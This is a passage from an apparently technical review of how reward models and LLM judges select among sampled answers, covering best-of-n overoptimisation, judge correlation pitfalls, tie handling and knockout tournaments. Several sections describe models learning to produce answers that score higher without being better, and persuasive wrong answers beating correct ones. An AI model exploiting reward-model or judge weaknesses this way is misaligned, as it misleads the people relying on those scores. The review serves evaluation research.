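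Convergence among the best candidates can also let worse ones win. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulates a contest in which 300 forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, and the lowest sum of squared errors wins. Each forecaster's predictions miss the true probabilities by a fixed amount, up or down at random, ranging evenly from 0 for the best forecaster to 0.3 for the worst. In a contest between two, a forecaster who misses by 0.1 beats one who misses by 0.2 in 92% of cases. But in the contest of 300, the winner is most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecasters never win.

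This happens because the best forecasters make almost the same predictions and so get almost the same score, as if they were a single contestant. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.5 and lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster always scores exactly 25. A forecaster who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random averages 26 with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect one. A forecaster who says 0.3 or 0.7 at random averages 29 with a standard deviation of about 2. Among hundreds of these, a few will be lucky enough to score around 23 and beat every perfect forecaster.

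This resembles the overoptimisation pattern in the two-group model of Yano and colleagues, where incorrect answers have lower but more variable scores on average. Selection still does some good, since the 100th of 300 is better than the median. The effect weakens when nobody is close to perfect. As Aldous raises the smallest error in the field from 0 to 0.15, better forecasters again become likelier to win, although the winners are still less concentrated among the very best than one might expect. Aldous also points out that the simulated forecasters err independently, whereas real ones work from the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. The result does not cover knockout tournaments, because all contestants in the simulation answer the same questions.

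*When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) examines selection in rounds more directly, using competition between firms. Half of the firms are skilled (skill 1) and half are not (skill 0), and performance is skill plus luck. In each period, the worst-performing 10% of 50 firms drop out and new ones replace them. A firm's luck stays the same for life. If luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck follows a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with 1 degree of freedom), the share rises at first, then falls back to nearly 50%. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

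Denrell and colleagues trace the turning point to the hazard function, the rate at which firms still above the bar fail as it rises. A skilled firm needs one unit less luck than an unskilled one to clear the same bar c, so its failure rate is the hazard function of luck at c − 1, while the unskilled firm's is the hazard function at c. For normal luck the hazard function always rises, so unskilled firms always fail faster. For heavy-tailed luck it eventually falls, and skilled firms then fail faster. By then, most of the remaining unskilled firms are extremely lucky and far above the bar.

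For a large population without replacements and with the same heavy-tailed luck, the peak is at a bar of c = 1, where the two failure rates are equal. At this bar, 37.5% of the firms survive and two thirds of the survivors are skilled. At a bar of 10, about 3% survive and only 53% of them are skilled, so the survivors are almost as mixed as the original population. With normal luck, 87% of survivors are skilled at a bar of 2 and 94% at a bar of 3, so these firms do become nearly equal in skill, as step 2 predicts.

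If firms instead draw new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising, even with heavy tails. Each round is then a separate test, so the early rounds remain informative however extreme the last one is. When luck is permanent, a firm's performance is fixed, so surviving many rounds shows only that this performance exceeds the final bar, and the earlier rounds add no information.

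A reward model that always gives the same text the same score repeats any error in every round, so ten rounds of cuts with it are equivalent to one severe cut. More rounds add no new evidence, but tests on new material can. Aldous quotes research on real forecasting tournaments in which organisers moved each year's top performers into elite teams. These forecasters stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of new questions, although working in teams may also have helped them.

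Repeated selection may still end up reducing the share of skilled firms when only part of each firm's luck is new in each period. Denrell and colleagues let each firm's heavy-tailed luck accumulate from period to period without fading. The share of skilled firms still rose and then fell when selection was severe enough, with 35% of firms replaced in each period. The same problem could occur when a second judge shares many of the first one's errors.

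## Can reward models tell good answers from very good ones?

Range restriction alone makes a reward model less accurate on finalists than on ordinary answers. Researchers need many pairs of good answers to measure how accurate real scoring methods are on strong answers, but random sampling produces few. Of 10,000 random pairs of answers to a prompt, about 100 have both answers in the top tenth, and about one has both in the top 1%.

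### Accuracy on stronger answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got around this shortage by sampling from two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The low-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B-Base, the version from before its developer trained it further, and the high-reward pairs came from the finished Qwen3-8B. On one set of general prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the base model's answer to the finished model's only 5% of the time. An ordinary answer from the finished model is therefore about as good as one the base model rarely produces.

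The scores came from checklists instead of a trained reward model. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each answer against the list, and the score was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting preferences with GPT-4.1's direct choices on 1,000 prompts.

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the checklist | Agreement on high-reward pairs | Agreement on low-reward pairs |
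|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair of very good answers | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs of very good answers | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Same, with answers from 16 different models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Because a tie counted as a wrong verdict, the checklists could score 40.3% without doing worse than guessing. A method that ties on a fraction t of pairs and guesses on the rest scores (1 − t)/2, which is below 50% whenever there are ties. If the checklists tied on 35% of the high-reward pairs, for example, they were right on 62% of the rest.

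Ties are likely when both answers are strong, because both meet all the basic criteria. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20 on a checklist. GPT-4.1 refined checklists by adding or rewriting criteria to separate the two highest-scoring answers. In this case, the new criteria included one that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

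Breaking ties could raise measured agreement even if the new criteria had nothing to do with quality. Deciding 18% of the pairs at random instead of leaving them tied would add 9 percentage points, about the whole improvement from 40.3% to 49.2%. Reinforcement learning on medical prompts gives better evidence that the criteria were useful. Models trained with the original checklists beat Qwen3-8B 21.7% of the time, compared with 31.4% for models trained with the four-pair version. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.335.

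The 26-point gap between high-reward and low-reward pairs is only a rough measure of lost discrimination, and the ties are not the only reason. Two answers from the finished model may be closer in quality than two from the base model, which would make GPT-4.1's choices less consistent. The two models' answers also differ in style, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the answers.

Training a conventional reward model on stronger answers did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs of answers from the base model and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer in each pair. They then used each reward model to train the base model. The version trained with the Gemini pairs won 22.4% of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B, while the version trained with the base model's pairs won 26.8%. Using both kinds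 of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged, which suggests that the reward model had learned features that the judge favours but that don't make the answers better.

### How much do errors at the top cost?

Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy among the best answers matters most, and they prove it for a softer rule that weights each answer by the exponential of its score. The same calculation works for best-of-n. An answer's quality here is its true rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One hypothetical reward model orders the bottom 90% of answers correctly but reverses the order of the top 10%, while another orders the top 10% correctly but reverses the order of the rest.

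| Answers sampled | Perfect ranking | Top tenth reversed | Bottom nine tenths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The reward model that misranks 90% of answers does almost as well as a perfect one when choosing among 64 samples, but worse than random choice when choosing among four. Ranking the best answers accurately is therefore enough only when there are many samples.

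The third column also shows that reversing the top tenth can't lower the winner's rank below 0.9, because the reward model misorders only answers that are already very good. The harm depends on how much quality varies within the top tenth. The much larger declines described earlier happen when bad answers receive top scores. The proof rules this out for small errors by assuming that all answers of equal quality get the same score.

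### Why an overall correlation misleads

A common way to check an automated judge is to correlate its scores with trusted ones over a large set of prompts and answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that this correlation can reveal little about how well the judge picks the best answer to a prompt. In the study, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site from 0 to 100. Three of the answers came from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. The study used the dataset's reference scores as a proxy for true quality.

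GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest GPT-5 score captured 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick, where 100% means always choosing the answer with the highest reference score. This method found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

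Some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and a judge can earn a high correlation by noticing this. To separate the two kinds of agreement, Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The contribution of agreement within prompts to the overall correlation is therefore

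0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers, and this cannot help choose between answers to the same prompt.

The choice of answers can also inflate the correlation. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

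Landesberg tested five more judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns nearly match, as predicted by the jointly normal model, in which a judge's gain is r times that of a perfect judge. Correlation and gain were further apart on RewardBench 2, where a correlation of 0.63 within prompts went with 87% of the possible gain.

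Rescaling the scores to match the reference scores better, without changing their order, raised the overall correlation by 23% on average. It made almost no difference to the captured gain, as expected, because the selection rule uses only the order of the scores.

### What direct comparison recovers

Many of GPT-5's failures in this experiment were ties. It used only about 20 different values on the 100-point scale. It gave the same score to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied on 16%. When it gave different scores, it agreed with the reference 68% of the time.

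Landesberg then showed GPT-5 7,000 pairs and asked which answer was better, with a tie allowed.

| Method | Pairs tied | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made both results look better. The 3,662 pairs that tied on separate scores but had different reference scores are more informative. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it preferred one in 98% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its verdicts on them were right. It could therefore often tell apart answers that it had scored the same. Its accuracy still depended on the gap in reference score, ranging from 66% for the smallest gaps to 94% for the largest.

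Asking for the same score repeatedly helped less. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy improved by only three percentage points.

Direct comparison lost its advantage in two small tests with four answers per prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, comparing all six pairs of answers captured 12% of the possible gain, while scoring each answer separately captured 26%. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, the figures were 69% and 80%. GPT-5's separate scores captured almost four times as much of the possible gain here as in the main experiment, so these 40 prompts are not a good guide to its usual performance.

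### Different scores for equally good answers

Reward models that output a continuous number rarely produce exact ties, but they can make the opposite mistake of separating answers that are equally good. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, measure the two abilities separately. For answers a and b with scores r(a) and r(b), and a tolerance ε below which a difference in score counts as a tie,

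discriminative ability = probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better

specificity = probability that r(a) and r(b) differ by at most ε, given that a and b are equally good

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament had several events, so several names are equally correct. The table gives some of the scores from Skywork V1, a widely used reward model.

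| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes, men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes, women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes, women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes, men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Robert Farah | yes, men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, yet their scores differ by 6.5 points. If we add Simona Halep, another correct name, and use a tolerance of 3 points, discriminative ability is 83% and specificity is 25%.

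Low specificity does not always hurt best-of-n. Preferring Djokovic to Cabal does no harm if both answers are correct. Low specificity does harm when equally good answers get such different scores that some rank below worse answers. If the only candidates were Farah and Sock, best-of-n with this reward model would choose the wrong answer.

Even a reward model that always ranks the better answer higher can have low specificity. Suppose quality comes in distinct levels, and the reward model's errors are spread evenly over a range just narrow enough that scores from neighbouring levels don't overlap. Viswanathan and colleagues show that, with ε measured as a fraction of the distance between levels, discriminative ability for neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, these are 99.5% and 19%. Best-of-n would never pick a worse answer with such a reward model, but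 a language model trained on its scores could learn to produce answers that score higher without being better.

They address this by grouping answers with similar scores. They score each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units each time, and use the spread to estimate how uncertain the score is. Answers go into the same group only if every pair is likely enough to differ in score by less than a set amount. Each answer's new score is the rank of its group.

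The test used the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, where prompts can have several correct answers. The tolerance was 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before → after grouping | Specificity, before → after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% → 97% | 42% → 53% |
| Skywork V2 | 98% → 96% | 45% → 50% |
| GRM | 97% → 83% | 41% → 79% |
| ArmoRM | 93% → 85% | 35% → 56% |

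The loss was small for the Skywork models but substantial for the other two. A stricter measure, the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, fell from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1 and from 83% to 35% for GRM. If best-of-n then chose at random within the top group, it would sometimes return an incorrect answer that had originally scored below a correct one.

Grouping helps more clearly in training. Viswanathan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with each reward model, with and without grouping. Of 24 comparisons, 10 favoured grouping by more than one standard deviation and none favoured the original scores by that much. But each setting had only three runs, so one failed run could widen the spread enough to hide a loss. In one comparison, average accuracy on competition mathematics was 52% without grouping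 and 33% with it because of a failed run, yet this counted as no difference.

### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on public benchmarks. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, the best reward models reach 94% on the original RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2. Most of these benchmarks treat one answer as better than the others, so they measure discriminative ability but not specificity. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 is an exception, but it makes up only a sixteenth of the benchmark's score. A model can also do well on Ties while giving correct answers very different rewards. Ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one counts for 60% of the Ties score. The other 40% depends on whether the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers.

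Some newer benchmarks imitate best-of-n. PPE, the benchmark from Frick and colleagues that supplied the pools of 32 answers discussed earlier, measures a reward model's accuracy at n = 32 and its highest accuracy at any n up to 32. If the accuracy at n = 32 is below the highest, that is a sign of overoptimisation, which pairwise accuracy cannot show directly.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on lists in which one answer is better than at least two others. A reward model passes only if it scores that answer above all the others. The table shows results on helpfulness, with GPT-4's ratings as the reference.

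| Model used as judge | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 71% |
| Eurus 7B | 82% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 37% |

Most of the drop comes from requiring several correct comparisons instead of one. A judge that is right 82% of the time would get two independent comparisons right 67% of the time and three 55% of the time. The lower figures therefore don't show that these judges are especially weak on strong answers. However, Zhou and colleagues found that results on lists predicted reward models' best-of-n performance on other benchmarks better than results on pairs did.

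Even so, a good result on short lists does not rule out overoptimisation. Eurus 7B had the second-highest list accuracy for helpfulness among the 19 models tested. It was also the only reward model in the PPE pools whose accuracy reliably rose and then fell, which happened on short Python exercises.

### How well does ordinary accuracy predict failure?

If score and quality were jointly normal with correlation r, accuracy on random pairs would equal 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. An accuracy of 75% would then mean a correlation of 0.71, which would determine the expected gain from best-of-n at every n.

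Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. The proxies' accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n performance, as judged by the gold model, and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning.

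These correlations are useful, but proxies with similar accuracy could behave very differently. As selection became stronger, the true score hardly fell with one gold model but clearly declined for nearly all proxies with another. Accuracy alone was therefore not enough to predict which combinations of proxy and gold model would overoptimise.

Wen and colleagues also varied the quality of the answers in the test pairs. The most predictive pairs combined a high-ranked answer with a middling one for reinforcement learning, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n. They attribute the difference to best-of-n being the milder form of optimisation. The top answers matter more as n grows, so this result is not a general argument against testing them. Including more answers per prompt also improved the predictions, usually by more than adding the same number of answers through new prompts.

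Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. People compared the resulting models in about 12,000 blind votes. Ordinary accuracy, meaning how often a reward model had matched individual human preferences, predicted the results best, ahead of the best-of-32 measures. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one area. But the training used a fixed set of answers, which limits the opportunity for overoptimisation, and Frick and colleagues suggest that the best-of-32 measures may be more useful where that risk is higher.

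Gui and colleagues made the most direct comparison between ordinary accuracy and a test of the upper tail, using the PPE pools. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, they split the prompts in half. On one half, they measured how often the reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, and how much more accurate its four highest-scoring answers were than average. On the other half, they checked whether limiting n improved accuracy. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test. A limit reliably helped in 9 of the 130 tests.

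| Measure | Chance of ranking a case where a limit helped above one where it did not |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top four answers, compared with average | 98.3% |
| Accuracy on pairs | 97.2% |
| Spread of the highest scores | 35.5% |

The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Ordinary accuracy probably did so well because most of the reward models that failed were poor at judging code across the whole range of answers, not just among the top ones. With 32 answers per prompt, the top four are also an eighth of the pool, far from the extreme tail that matters when n is in the thousands.

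Ranking pairs accurately doesn't guarantee that a reward model will choose well among many answers. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet the true quality of the chosen answers fell as n grew because the model's errors varied most for bad answers. The spread of the highest scores is the only measure in the table that doesn't require correct answers for comparison, and it was worse than guessing at predicting failures.

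## Does a single-elimination tournament choose better than the highest score?

A single-elimination tournament starts from the same n sampled answers as best-of-n. A program pairs them at random, asks a judge which answer in each pair is better, and discards the losers. It then pairs the winners and repeats until one answer is left. If a round has an odd number of answers, one advances without a match. Each match removes one answer, so a tournament takes n − 1 matches, which is 7 for eight answers and 63 for 64. There are far fewer rounds (three and six in these cases), and the matches within a round can run at the same time.

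A single-elimination tournament picks the same answer as best-of-n if the judge is an ordinary reward model that gives each answer one fixed score, and the higher score always wins. The top-scoring answer beats every opponent it could meet, so it wins under any draw. The only exception is a tie for the top score, which would be settled by chance. The draw does affect which answer finishes second, because the two highest scorers may meet in the first round, but a developer who wants a single answer can skip the matches and take the one with the highest score.

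A tournament can choose a different answer from the highest-scoring one only if its verdicts depend on something other than each answer's fixed score. The judge may notice a difference when it reads two answers together that it would have missed in either one alone. Its verdicts may also vary at random, or be inconsistent, so that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Of these, only reading the answers together can add information about quality. For example, when GPT-5 compared answers to which it had given equal scores, it correctly separated most of them.

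Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove that learned comparisons can succeed where learned right-or-wrong labels fail. In essence, one of their examples numbers answers from the most cautious to the boldest and gives each prompt its own cut-off, up to which every answer is acceptable. For a new prompt, the cut-off is unknown, and the language model produces only the last acceptable answer and the first unacceptable one, equally often. A reward model that must label each answer 0 or 1 can do no better than chance. Comparing the two answers is easy, because the more cautious one is never worse. The example does not show that tournaments beat ordinary reward models, because a reward model with continuous scores could give cautious answers higher scores. The paper leaves the case of continuous scores open.

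### How the share of correct answers changes in each round

Suppose answers are either correct or wrong. Let f be the share of correct answers entering a round, and p the chance that a correct answer beats a wrong one. Two correct answers meet with probability f², and a correct one then advances for certain. A correct and a wrong answer meet with probability 2f(1 − f), and the correct one advances with probability p. The share of correct answers after the round is therefore

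f′ = f² + 2f(1 − f)p

or, rearranged,

f′ = f + (2p − 1) f(1 − f)

The share rises if p is above one half, falls if p is below it, and otherwise stays the same. The table starts from f = 0.3, and each row gives the chance that a tournament of a given size returns a correct answer.

| Rounds | Answers sampled | p = 0.8 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
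| 1 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

With p = 0.8, the judge gets one in five of these mixed matches wrong, yet the winner of a tournament among 32 answers is correct 92% of the time. Once most of the remaining answers are correct, each further round multiplies the failure rate by about 2(1 − p), which is 0.4 for p = 0.8 and 0.8 for p = 0.6. A perfect selector would fail only if all 32 answers were wrong, which happens about once in 90,000 tries.

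### When the surviving wrong answers are the persuasive ones

The calculation above keeps p constant, but p can fall from round to round because the judge removes the easy mistakes first. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, 65% contain ordinary mistakes, and 5% are wrong but persuasive. Correct and persuasive answers each beat ordinary wrong ones 90% of the time, but a correct answer loses to a persuasive one 80% of the time.

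| Answers sampled | Chance that the winner is correct | Chance that the winner is persuasive but wrong | p in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 85% |
| 2 | 45% | 9% | 79% |
| 4 | 59% | 14% | 66% |
| 8 | 67% | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 64% | 33% | 26% |
| 32 | 53% | 46% | 21% |
| 64 | 39% | 61% | 20% |

This judge picks the correct answer in 85% of random pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. But after three rounds, most of the wrong answers still in the tournament are persuasive, and a correct answer loses to a wrong one more than half the time. More samples then make the result worse, as in overoptimisation with a reward model.

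The same formula applies to selection by a fixed score if p is measured again in each round. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrates the top 2% of answers, p falls from 64% in the first round to 59%, 50%, 39% and 28% in the next four, which is why accuracy peaked so early.

There is little direct evidence on whether real judges get worse in later rounds. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) had three Llama models mark pairs of university exam answers and pairs of translations, advanced the higher-marked text in each pair, and compared the marks with those of human experts. For exam answers, the correlation was 0.48 among those eliminated in the first round and 0.56 among those that went further. For translations, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.15. These figures don't measure p, because they pool texts from many questions, and texts that went further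 also had more marks to average.

### What a tournament can guarantee

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a tournament's failure rate can be made arbitrarily small under two assumptions. First, the language model must have a nonzero probability, p_gen, of answering the prompt correctly. Second, given any correct answer and any wrong one, the judge must prefer the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which is above one half. The same language model can write the answers and judge them, so the method needs no reward model. The judge compares each pair K times and the answer with more wins advances, with ties broken by a coin flip.

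Their first theorem covers the case in which both n and K grow:

probability of failure ≤ (1 − p_gen)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that none of the n answers is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct answer is eliminated. Such an answer meets at most one wrong opponent in each of the log₂ n rounds (rounded up), and the exponential bounds the chance that the judge picks this opponent in most of the K comparisons.

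The bound is very loose. With p_gen = 0.3, p_comp = 0.8 and n = 32, it guarantees a failure rate below about 1% only when K is at least 35. If the comparisons are independent and p_comp is exactly 0.8 for every pair, the round-by-round formula gives a failure rate of only 0.3% with K = 5.

The second theorem keeps K fixed and increases only n. The same formula now gives a lower bound on f′, where p is now the chance that the correct answer wins the majority vote. While f is below one half, each round multiplies it by at least 1 + (p − 0.5). Once f is above one half, each round multiplies the failure rate by at most 1 − (p − 0.5). The failure rate therefore shrinks as a power of n, even if the judge compares each pair only once.

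Both results require the judge to be better than chance on every mixed pair, so they do not cover the persuasive answers in the example. Chen and colleagues call this requirement restrictive and propose a league instead. In a league, each answer meets K randomly chosen opponents, and the one with the highest share of wins is selected. The guarantee then requires only that some correct answers have a higher average win rate against ordinary samples than any wrong answer.

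A league can therefore pick a correct answer even when some wrong answers regularly beat correct ones, as long as those wrong answers do less well against the rest. Suppose the persuasive answers still beat correct ones 80% of the time but beat ordinary wrong ones only half the time. Their average win rate is then 59%, against 74.5% for correct answers, so a large enough league picks a correct answer. A large enough knockout still picks a persuasive one, because the ordinary wrong answers that could have beaten it are eliminated early. With the original numbers, the persuasive answers win 85% of their matches on average, and the league fails too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually successful wrong answer would make the league fail, much as it makes best-of-n fail.

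One test of the single-elimination tournament used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B writing and judging the answers. Accuracy rose from 45% with one answer to 55% with a tournament among 64. A tournament among 8 answers beat majority voting among 64, with at most 40 model calls instead of 64. With Llama alone, the tournament had no consistent advantage over majority voting.

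The researchers also selected questions for which the two assumptions seemed to hold in earlier runs, excluding those the models always answered correctly. In new runs on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off. It came closer to 100% when they kept only questions on which the judge had done especially well. On another benchmark, more samples helped all the models on engineering questions, but on philosophy questions Llama on its own improved more than Qwen or the mixture. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparison helps most when the judge can check two lines of reasoning against each other, and less when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

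The experiment does not show whether a tournament beats best-of-n, because Chen and colleagues did not include a reward model. They argued that adding one would make a fair comparison difficult.

### Why repeating a comparison helps only so much

If a judge's errors are random, repeating a comparison and taking the majority vote reduces them. A judge who is right 80% of the time is right 90% of the time over three comparisons and 94% over five. A fourth comparison doesn't improve on three, because it can change the result only by creating a tie, which a coin flip must settle. Two comparisons are also no better than one. If the judge is right with probability p, both comparisons are right with probability p², and they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the coin is right half the time. The total is p² + p(1 − p) = p. Chen and colleagues used four comparisons per pair with Llama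 and Qwen, and two with more expensive models. By this calculation, they would have done as well with three and one, unless the repeats differed in some useful way, such as coming from different models.

Repeating a comparison cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge always decides 80% of mixed pairs correctly and always gets the other 20% wrong, its accuracy is 80% whether it compares each pair once or a hundred times. If the judge picks the correct answer only 40% of the time on some pair, repetition lowers accuracy on that pair. The correct answer wins a majority of five comparisons 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time.

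Two answers meet at most once in a knockout, so fixed errors scattered over pairs without any pattern do no more harm than random ones, and the formula with p = 0.8 still holds. Fixed errors do more harm when many of them favour the same wrong answers, which can then win round after round.

### Judges that reason about two answers at once

*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The model writes out a check of each solution and labels it correct or incorrect. The training data were 432,000 judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash that matched the known answers. If the model labels only one solution correct, that solution advances. If it labels both correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, both are eliminated.

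The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with 64 samples per problem. Liu and colleagues tested eight other reward models, and the third column gives the best result among them for each language model.

| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best-of-64, best reward model | Majority voting | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 56.2% | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 80.4% |
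| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.2% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 77.4% |

The advantage over majority voting was smaller on harder olympiad problems, with an average of 33.9% against 32.8%, and majority voting did better in two of nine settings.

These results do not isolate the effect of the tournament, because the judge was also trained differently and wrote out its reasoning before deciding. Reading two solutions together was evidently not enough to produce the higher accuracy. One of the eight other reward models also read solutions in pairs, but scored them without reasoning, and it averaged 62.4% on MATH-500, the lowest of the eight and well below the tournament's 73.0%.

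A closer comparison used a "critic", which reasons about one solution at a time. Liu and colleagues trained it and a new pairwise judge on the same problems with the same amount of compute. The pairwise judge was more accurate at deciding whether solutions were correct, with 70.4% against the critic's 67.7% on MATH problems and 64.2% against 56.9% on olympiad problems. With 64 samples, the tournament reached 79.2% on MATH-500. A majority vote among the solutions that the critic didn't reject reached 78.6%, only three fewer problems out of 500. Picking the critic's highest-scoring solution reached 76.4%, down from 78.6% with 16 samples. Qwen2.5 7B wrote all the test answers in this comparison, and with that model the tournament had led the best of the other reward models by only 2.4 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the larger leads with the Llama models came from written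 reasoning and how much from judging answers in pairs.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges that reason about two answers and must then pick one. It tested them on the pools of 32 answers from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, which cover general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Method of selection | General knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Average |
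|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 67.0% | 56.3% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 56.9% | 46.3% | 56.0% |
| Tournament, 7-billion-parameter judge | 69.1% | 82.0% | 49.2% | 66.8% |
| Tournament, 32-billion-parameter judge | 81.3% | 89.8% | 61.1% | 77.4% |
| Same, majority of five verdicts per match | 83.0% | 91.8% | 64.3% | 79.7% |

The improvement was largest in mathematics, where a judge can check the working. Written reasoning seems to help with this. In the reasoning category of RewardBench, which tests reward models on single pairs, the larger judge scored 98.3%, while a version trained on the same data without written reasoning scored 90.9%. Across all categories the two were close, at 91.2% and 90.4%. The paper has no tournament results for the non-reasoning version, so we can't tell how much of the gain in the table comes from reasoning.

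In a separate test with eight answers to each mathematics problem, the 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for majority voting and 91.7% for a perfect selector. Accuracy rose in each of the three rounds, so these small tournaments showed no sign that p had fallen below one half on average.

### Judging one aspect at a time

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) provides the most informative test of the tournament itself. Five verifiers vote on each match. Each is a language model that compares the two answers on one aspect, such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or the number of mistakes. The verifiers need no training, and each may state no preference.

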